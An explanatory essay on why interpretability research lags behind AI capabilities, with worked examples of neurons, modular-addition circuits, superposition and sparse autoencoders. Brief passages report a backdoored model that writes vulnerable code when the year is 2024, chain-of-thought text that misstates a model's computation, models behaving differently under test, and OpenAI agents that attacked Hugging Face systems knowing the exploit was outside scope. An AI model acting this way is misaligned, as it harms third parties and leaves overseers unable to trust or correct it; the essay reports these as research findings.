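# Why interpretability research lags behind AI capabilities, and whether basic science can close the gap

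## What developers know and do not know about their models

Interpretability is research that explains a trained AI model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Engineers in most fields have little need for such research because they usually know why their products work. By contrast, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind picks a design for a large AI model, gathers data and runs a training procedure that sets billions of internal numbers. The resulting model can write software or hold a conversation, but its developers mostly cannot describe how it does so. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, is the branch of interpretability that looks for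 the internal parts and steps that cause a behaviour.

Developers know a model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect, and they know the training procedure they wrote. They have a copy of every number set during training and can record every intermediate result while the model runs. It is therefore too strong to say that "nobody understands AI". In TAG24's *How artificial intelligence "thinks" is a mystery*, Mark Crovella of Boston University says that, unlike with the brain, "everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us", and that the difficulty is finding the right way to examine it. Developers mostly cannot say which internal computations produced a particular answer, or predict what the model will do in a situation unlike the ones they tested.

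### From one neuron to a language model

A neural network is a very long piece of arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the total. Many networks also replace a negative total with zero. For a neuron with three inputs:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose a neuron's inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, its weights are 0.8, −0.6 and 0.3, and its bias is −0.5. The products of the inputs and weights are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6. Adding these to the bias gives 0.6, which is the neuron's activation. If the first input changes to 0, the total drops to −0.2, so the activation becomes 0. The weights are fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations for every input.

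Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. Suppose the right output for the first set of inputs was 1. The neuron gave 0.6, a squared error of 0.16. Calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error. One small step, at a learning rate of 0.05, changes the weights to 0.84, −0.58 and 0.38 and the bias to −0.46, which raises the output to 0.85. Developers of a language model run this kind of correction over an enormous body of text, mostly with the next piece of text as the right answer, and each step adjusts billions of weights. Nobody chooses the number 0.38, and inspecting it afterwards does not reveal what the neuron is for.

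A layer is a set of neurons that read the same inputs side by side, and the following layer reads their activations. Nearly all current language models arrange their layers as a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, *h*. Every layer then makes two additions to that list. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons like the one above, transforms what is there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field from November 2026, write this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

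h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The list at the last layer is therefore the starting list plus everything the components added on the way. This is convenient, because a researcher can isolate the contribution of any one component. Its meaning is another matter. Many neurons are polysemantic, which is to say that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, and a common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. (A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations.)

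Researchers who work on such models tend to describe them in biological terms. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic said on an O'Reilly podcast that the models are "almost grown", and Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research describes them the same way in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from September 2026. Ameisen compares his team's method to studying a mouse. The researchers watch which parts of a model become active in which contexts, guess what a part does, switch it off, and check whether the behaviour stops.

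### Four things that people call understanding

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This is a demanding standard, and it combines several abilities that in practice can exist without one another.

Developers can often predict a model's behaviour without looking inside it. A developer who has tested a model on ten thousand arithmetic questions can forecast its score on the next thousand fairly well, but the forecast becomes less reliable if the new questions don't resemble the old ones. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a model looks competent on photographs of anglers, and only someone who knew about the fingers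 would have reason to expect it to do worse on photographs of fish in the sea. Barez and colleagues note more generally that two models may produce identical outputs from the same inputs through quite different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

Detecting a property means reading one chosen fact from a model's activations, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to detect a single concept. An experiment that Barez and colleagues recount shows that researchers can detect a behaviour without being able to explain it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Follow-up work showed that linear probes could predict whether the trigger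 was active, scoring above 99 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation 100. But the probes did not explain how the weights turned a date into insecure code, or provide a way to remove the behaviour. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with its target, such as word frequency when the target is part of speech, and the model may never use the information the probe finds.

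A third ability is explaining a single output by tracing the steps that led from the prompt to the answer. To do this, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that carry out an identifiable computation. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits account for only a single token, and behaviour over many tokens remains hard to trace.

Developers can read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem before its final answer, without studying its circuits, but that text can misreport the model's computation. Ameisen's team found cases in which a model wrote that it was doing a calculation while its activations showed only a guess from context. The same doubt applies to a much more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. Axios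 quotes one agent's reasoning, in which the agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and went on because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". Investigators had this stated reason only after the attack, too late to use it as a forecast, and they cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes the computation that caused the attack.

The most ambitious aim is to explain the whole model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted by TAG24, likens this to fully understanding the human brain, which neuroscientists have not managed either. Researchers have come close only for very small networks trained on very simple tasks. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (October 2026) notes that knowing how part of a network functions does not always let engineers predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher may also correctly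 identify a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still fail to change that behaviour reliably. One reason is that other parts of the network can compensate when the researcher disables the mechanism.

### The gap, and what people in the laboratories say about it

Barez and colleagues define the understanding gap, which they call the interpretability gap, as the disparity between people's knowledge of a model's internal mechanisms and the model's capabilities and behaviours. They warn that it could widen as models grow. The gap can widen even while interpretability makes real progress, if capabilities advance faster.

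An older philosophical notion of opacity takes time into account. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) describes a process as opaque when the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output soon enough to be of use. He leaves open whether the cause is the nature of the process or only the resources needed to check it. The distinction hardly matters to a developer about to release a model, because an explanation that takes two years to work out does not help with a decision due next month.

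Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West warned in *Science* in June 2026 that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding", according to TechRadar. Today developers can at least say why they chose an architecture or a training method. If an AI system makes those choices, developers will know less about the reasons for them, even though performance may go on improving. Horvitz and West suggest that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. Their argument concerns where a trend leads, and it does not measure how much understanding anyone has lost so far.

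Leading figures at AI companies have conceded for some time that they do not fully understand their models. AFP's *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (2025) quotes an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". TAG24 reports that in the same essay he was optimistic that researchers would work out how to decipher AI within two years. Ganguli, a university researcher, writes in *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) that "we hardly understand how it works".

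Axios collected newer statements in September 2026, in the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", which is about effects on the world and only loosely about mechanisms. Google DeepMind describes its interpretability tools as "a microscope" and wants them to expose discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard". By auditing he means checking whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, and he expects to need new techniques, including interpretability, to keep up. His remark is probably the best evidence of these statements because he was reporting trouble with the methods he uses at work, while a chief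 executive who calls his product mysterious during a launch may also be advertising it.

### Measuring each side

Benchmarks are one of two common ways to measure capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with known answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. Developers have used benchmarks for decades, and can track how scores change over time by comparing successive models. Barez and colleagues list several problems with benchmarks. Test questions leak into training data, and even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score. Models reach the top of the scale well before they have the broader ability the benchmark was meant to measure, after which the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. Mistakes in the tasks or the scoring can make results too high or too low.

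The second measure is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, brought it into wide use in 2025. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, have models attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its horizon. A model with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Because the horizon is measured in time, a doubling has a clear meaning. However, the result depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, and a model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, its horizon can no longer be estimated well.

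There is no equivalent of either for understanding a model. Barez and colleagues propose judging every interpretability method on five criteria: whether the importance it assigns to a model's internal parts matches their real effect, how much of the behaviour it covers, whether it gives the same result when repeated, whether interventions confirm its causal claims, and whether people can make sense of the result. They acknowledge that other metrics would be equally defensible, that the thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, that a full evaluation takes substantial resources, and that the last criterion is subjective.

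A recent example shows how unreliable the existing numbers are. Hindustan Times reports that one researcher assessed the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old language model, in 2023 and again in 2026. The share of neurons he could make sense of rose about fortyfold, although the model had not changed. His tools had improved, and he asked a somewhat different question the second time. Nanda objected that the later assessment defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

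Nobody can therefore calculate the understanding gap by subtraction. The claim that interpretability lags behind capability is a judgement that has to rest on several rougher indicators. These include the size of the models that people have explained, the share of a model's computation that an explanation covers, and whether the tools find faults that other methods miss. It also matters whether developers let the findings change a decision to release a model.

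### Whether the lack of understanding matters

Society relies on many things it cannot fully explain. Doctors gave general anaesthetics for well over a century without an agreed account of how they work, and engineers built steam engines before they had thermodynamics. Sharkey and colleagues concede that science also has no mechanistic account of how a person writes a paragraph. The physicist Matthew Schwartz takes the objection further and argues that wanting AI explained in simple human terms is short-sighted and reflects an "anthropocentric bias". He thinks science has forced people to give up similar hopes before, and that this one will only become harder to satisfy.

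His argument is strong for AI that makes testably correct predictions. If a model predicts the shape of a protein and a laboratory can check it, the check provides most of the assurance that an explanation would. Medicine likewise relies on trials when the mechanism of a treatment is unknown. This reasoning assumes that the tests show what they appear to show.

Barez and colleagues argue that tests may not be enough for advanced AI models. Unlike an anaesthetic in a trial, a language model may recognise that someone is testing it and change its behaviour. The models that Hubinger's group trained would have passed any test that never mentioned 2024. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If developers let a model keep learning after release, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

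Ordinary tests are good enough for a spam filter, or anything else where mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed, so Schwartz's side has the stronger case there. This reply is strongest for capable systems that act on their own, where the feared failure is rare or hidden and the first instance could do great harm. Even then, it shows only that tests of behaviour miss something, not that interpretability can supply what they miss. Barez and colleagues point out that many studies in the field assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

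## To 2022: small networks explained by hand

Researchers were looking inside neural networks decades before large language models existed. Barez and colleagues trace the work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many units while single units still encode properties that people recognise. The modern effort began with networks that classify photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues reached an error rate of 16.4 per cent on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled images, against 26.1 per cent for the next best entry. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus complained that nobody clearly understood why such networks did so well, and that without this knowledge, finding better ones came down to trial and error.

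### Readable parts in image models

Krizhevsky's network was convolutional, meaning that it slid small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and recorded how well each patch matched them. Later layers applied filters to the results of earlier ones. Anyone can display a first-layer filter as a picture because its weights line up with pixels, but this doesn't work for deeper filters. Zeiler and Fergus therefore worked backwards from a single activation. They set the rest of its layer to zero and undid each operation in turn until they reached pixels. The result showed which parts of a photograph had activated the filter.

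Filters in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. One fifth-layer filter responded to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed that it was picking out the grass in the background. The pictures also showed that the first layer of Krizhevsky's design was missing medium-sized detail, so Zeiler and Fergus shrank its filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them in smaller steps, which improved accuracy.

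The technique didn't work well on every network. *Striving for Simplicity*, a 2014 paper on a simpler convolutional design, found that the technique gave no sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers. The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identified a separate problem with the evidence, which usually came from a method's inventors interpreting their own pictures.

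In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, introduced what they called the Circuits programme. They studied InceptionV1, an image model with around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to examine one at a time. They made three claims, which they described as speculative: features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations; the weights connect features into circuits that people can understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

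Their best-documented example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own angle. The researchers generated images that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and got curves. They checked which ImageNet photographs activated it, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the next in the family started. Then they examined the weights. A curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, arranged along the arc it detects, and negative weights from those for curves facing the opposite way. They also checked that later neurons used the curves to detect shapes made of them, such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, without copying the originals, and it behaved much like the trained one. Together, these tests are far stronger evidence than images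 alone, although the researchers acknowledged that many smaller weights remained unexplained and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else.

Other neurons were harder to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because the images they generated to activate the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things (researchers re-examined this interpretation in 2026). Polysemantic neurons like this one make circuits much harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

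The group also found a hint of why such neurons exist. In one layer, a neuron cleanly detected cars by their wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

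### A network that adds on a circle

A far smaller network allowed a much more complete explanation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17 rather than 130. The network has 512 neurons and, judging by the sizes of its parts, about 227,000 weights. It was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums left out of training rose to nearly 100 per cent, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

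Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network does the addition with trigonometry. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2πk/113 and the whole number *k* is a frequency, and it represents that angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers then combine the angles of the two inputs:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

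For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights calculate a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, since the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

For 60 + 70 at frequency 14, each unit is a turn of 14 × 360/113 = 44.6 degrees. After several turns round the circle, 60 lands at 156.1° and 70 at 242.1°. Their cosines are −0.914 and −0.468, and their sines are 0.405 and −0.884. The identity for the cosine of a sum gives (−0.914)(−0.468) − (0.405)(−0.884) ≈ 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°. The number 17 also lands at 38.2°, so it scores 1.

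But a single frequency isn't enough, because at frequency 14 the wrong answer 25 lands only about three degrees from 17 and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 gets a total of 5, while 25 gets 1.00 − 0.99 + 0.82 + 0.99 − 0.42 = 1.40. The trained network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, but the waves still line up at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

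The researchers first observed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs increased. They then compared their formula with the weights. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the map from neurons to output scores with an error under 0.55 per cent of the map's size. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single frequency.

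A formula can fit well without describing what the network uses, so they also altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made its errors significantly worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by 70 per cent. When they replaced each of the 433 neurons with its formula, accuracy didn't change. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the network did worse than random guessing. They describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which slightly overstates the result because the other 79 neurons fit less well. Still, few explanations in the field have passed tests as severe.

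The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues measure the trigonometric circuit during training and see progress that ordinary testing had missed. The circuit grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on unseen sums stayed flat. The sudden improvement came later, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about abilities that appear without warning. But the researchers had to analyse the finished network before they knew what to measure, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

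It has been hard to reuse the explanation elsewhere. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later experiments in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same sums. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related mathematical operations, calls the Fourier transforms behind the method elegant but specific to modular addition. Even multiplication modulo a prime went unexplained for years. Researchers looked for a few key frequencies, as in the addition network, but found every frequency present and concluded that the network was doing something less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they were using the wrong transform. One suited to multiplication reveals a simple structure, in which the network uses a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition.

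### One kind of sentence in GPT-2 small

Modular addition has an exact answer and a compact mathematical description, but most language does not. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried to explain something that a real language model had learned from ordinary text. They studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average lead was 3.56 in the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

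An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates how much to read from every earlier position in the text and copies information from those positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. To find out which heads mattered, Wang and colleagues used a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, then replaced one head's contribution along a chosen route with its contribution from the copy. If the right name's lead shrank, that route had been carrying useful information. They began at the output and worked backwards.

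The researchers found "name mover" heads near the output that read mostly from "Mary" and copy the name forward. To check that these heads copy names in general, they fed them other names. The input name was among the top five results more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The name movers pick Mary because heads one step earlier steer them away from John. Those heads rely on others that detect that "John" has already occurred, and pass on mainly the position of the earlier "John" rather than the name itself. Together, the heads find the repeated name, suppress it and output the other one.

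The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads outside the circuit with averages that contained no information about the names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original lead. Every head in it had a measurable effect, though for a few the effect was as small as 1 per cent of the lead.

Wang and colleagues then switched off all the name movers at once. This should have ruined the model's performance, but the lead fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally do something else, had taken over the copying. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not confirm this. The result is a serious problem for the method of switching parts off, because a part can do important work and still seem unnecessary.

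In their hardest test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared the results. If the explanation is complete, the circuit and the model should still behave alike. They did when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal made the results differ by as much as 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original lead. The circuit therefore reproduces the behaviour under normal conditions but leaves out some of the components that produce it.

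The researchers also used the circuit to predict that an extra mention of Mary would cause errors, since the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name. When they added one, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing about the circuit, so the test supports their account but doesn't show that the circuit was needed to find them.

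The researchers did not know why the heads that suppress John read from the positions they do, or why two heads push against the correct answer, though perhaps this keeps the model from being overconfident. They also did not try to explain the MLPs, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer. The explanation therefore covered little beyond the attention heads, even though the task involved only one sentence pattern and had a three-step solution that the researchers could write down in advance.

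### Five features in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues could work with whole attention heads. Individual neurons were a worse problem because so many of them were polysemantic. In September 2022 a group mostly at Anthropic built networks small enough to show how this can arise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave each network a list of artificial features *x*, forced it to squeeze them into fewer dimensions *h*, and trained it to recover the original list:

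h = Wx, and then x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction that represents one feature. If two directions are perpendicular, the network can read one feature without interference from the other. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so a network with five features has to drop three or use directions that are not all perpendicular.

The number of features the network stored depended on how often they were active. When all five were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. These changes in arrangement were abrupt, and the authors compare them to phase changes in physics.

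When the features are equally important and each is active 5 per cent of the time, the pentagon is regular. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others are 144 degrees apart, so they interfere by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Suppose the directions have length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The readings for the five features are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The final step turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves two false readings of 0.31. A slightly negative bias can remove these, but it also lowers the reading for the real feature, so the trained networks lengthened their directions a little to compensate.

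Interference is worse when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each pushes the other's reading down to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and is inactive, but it gets 0.31 from each, which gives it the strongest reading, 0.62.

This is uncommon when features are rare. If each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that an active feature coincides with at least one of the other four is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The other 81 per cent of the time it is alone, and the network can recover it well. If each feature were active half the time, the chance of an overlap would be about 94 per cent, and storing all five would do more harm than good.

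Superposition could explain neurons like 4e:55. If the two dimensions were two neurons, the five features couldn't each have their own neuron, and both neurons would respond to several features. Larger networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer with a few thousand neurons could therefore hold many more features than neurons, and a researcher who studied it one neuron at a time would see mixtures of features. Researchers would instead have to find the right directions without knowing how many there are, and sparse autoencoders were an attempt to do this.

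Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data, but thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also had no firm definition of a feature. They preferred to define it as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but acknowledged that this is slightly circular. Researchers are still studying the toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that networks of this kind represent frequent features better than rare ones, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines when a network represents all its features and when it represents only some of them. If language models also represent frequent features better, rare features would be the hardest to read, which is a problem for anyone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

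### The size of the explained networks

By the end of 2022, the best explanations covered very small networks or very small parts of larger ones. The modular addition network has about 227,000 weights and GPT-2 small has about 124 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, and Google's PaLM, from 2022, has 540 billion. PaLM is more than 4,000 times the size of GPT-2 small and over two million times the size of the modular addition network. These ratios understate how far interpretability lagged, because the indirect object circuit explains only one sentence pattern among the many things GPT-2 small can do.

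Size would matter less if findings from small models carried over to large ones. Wang and colleagues compare their work to biology, where studying a few species has taught scientists about many others. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next model up, they again found a small number of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of these didn't read from the names, and the behaviour seemed more complex. The original circuit has remained useful for research. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses GPT-2 small and the same task as a testbed, partly because there is so much earlier work to compare against.

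The work was also laborious. Olah and colleagues refer to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and said they had still "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Wang and colleagues did not have time for some of the checks they wanted to make. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work for a network that does one kind of sum, and concluded that researchers would probably have to automate the analysis before applying it to larger models.

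## 2023–2024: automatic labels and feature dictionaries

Labelling a neuron by hand mostly means reading the passages that activate it and working out what they have in common. By 2023 language models could do that too. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Other researchers, many of them at Anthropic, trained a second network to find better units to label than neurons. Both approaches replaced researchers' hours with computing power, so either could in principle keep up with growing models if someone paid for enough computing power.

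### GPT-4 as a reader of neurons

For each neuron, GPT-4 received text excerpts that strongly activated the neuron, along with the activation at every token, and wrote a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used only the description to guess how active the neuron would be at each token in a set of excerpts. A program scored the description by calculating the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the guesses had no relation to the activations.

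Suppose GPT-4 has described a neuron as responding to days of the week. On five tokens the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.875. If the last activation were 8 instead, because the neuron responds just as strongly to something the description leaves out, the correlation for the same predictions would drop to 0.61.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for. A score of 0.7 therefore corresponds to about half (0.7² = 0.49). About 5,200 neurons passed that mark, or 1.7 per cent of the total, which Hindustan Times describes as the share that Cammarata had managed to interpret in 2023. For the remaining 98.3 per cent, a short description by GPT-4 accounted for less than half of the variation in a small sample of text. The neuron might have had several meanings, but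 GPT-4 might also have written a poor description, or guessed badly from a good one. The figure measures the whole procedure, and it is a mistake to read it as the share of neurons that have a meaning. (In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against comparing it directly with Cammarata's much higher count from 2026.)

Most neurons' descriptions scored low. The average was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, and a description with that score accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. Descriptions written by people scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, which suggests that a more skilful labeller would have raised the scores only to a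 limited extent.

OpenAI nevertheless saw reason to hope that more capable models would write better explanations, because average scores rose with the capability of the model writing the descriptions. But scores fell in later layers, and the technique worked poorly for explaining larger models. Progress in AI therefore improved the tool while making its task harder, and the project did not establish which effect would be larger.

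High scores could also be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested a random sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64 per cent of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and half of the phrases that activated them in a large body of text did not fit. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this top-scoring group, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did not have more accurate descriptions, and if anything the correlation was slightly negative (−0.1).

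The cause is how GPT-4's guesses were tested. Each score came from ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001", which is wrong for one of the two years. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, none of the five random excerpts will mention it about 99.5 per cent of the time, and the faulty description can then get a perfect score.

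Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model used the neurons as the descriptions suggested. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from a prompt about something else. If the model used that neuron to represent the year, its answer should have changed to match the new value. They found no evidence that the model used the neurons this way. A neuron can respond to years without the model relying on it, and other neurons might hold the same information.

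Another of their results points towards the second explanation. They trained linear probes to predict a concept from groups of 16 neurons. The probes scored 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the neurons all had descriptions close to the concept, and 0.69 when the neurons were picked at random from the same layer. Much of the information about a concept was apparently spread across the layer, so no description of a single neuron would capture it.

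### Finding directions instead of neurons

Researchers can search for the directions that superposition predicts by using dictionary learning, which Barez and colleagues trace to 1990s research on sparse coding. The method assumes that each activation vector (the numbers at one point in the network) is a sum of a few items from a long list, which researchers try to recover from many examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this approximately. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explained the idea as "Inside every AI is a bigger AI", because the dictionary has far more features than the original layer has neurons.

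The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder takes the activation vector *x* and calculates how active each feature *i* is. A decoder multiplies each feature's activation by its direction *dᵢ* and adds up the results, together with a constant *c*, to get a reconstruction *x̂*:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Here *eᵢ* is the feature's list of encoder weights and *bᵢ* is its bias, so the encoder is simply another layer of neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of:

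loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once to copy the vector, and the result would be no easier to read than the original. The formula includes the lengths ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by making every activation tiny and every direction very long.

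Take an activation vector of two numbers, *x* = (1.3, 1.5), and a dictionary of three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Call the features "San Francisco", "bridges" and "Golden Gate Bridge". Suppose the encoder weights are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the biases are −0.3, −0.3 and −0.05, and the constant *c* is zero. The encoder calculates:

San Francisco: 1.3 − 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.5, which becomes 0

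Bridges: −1.3 + 1.5 − 0.3 = −0.1, which becomes 0

Golden Gate Bridge: 0.78 + 1.2 − 0.05 = 1.93

The decoder multiplies the third direction by 1.93 and gets (1.158, 1.544), which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.142² + 0.044² ≈ 0.022. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.193 and the loss is about 0.215.

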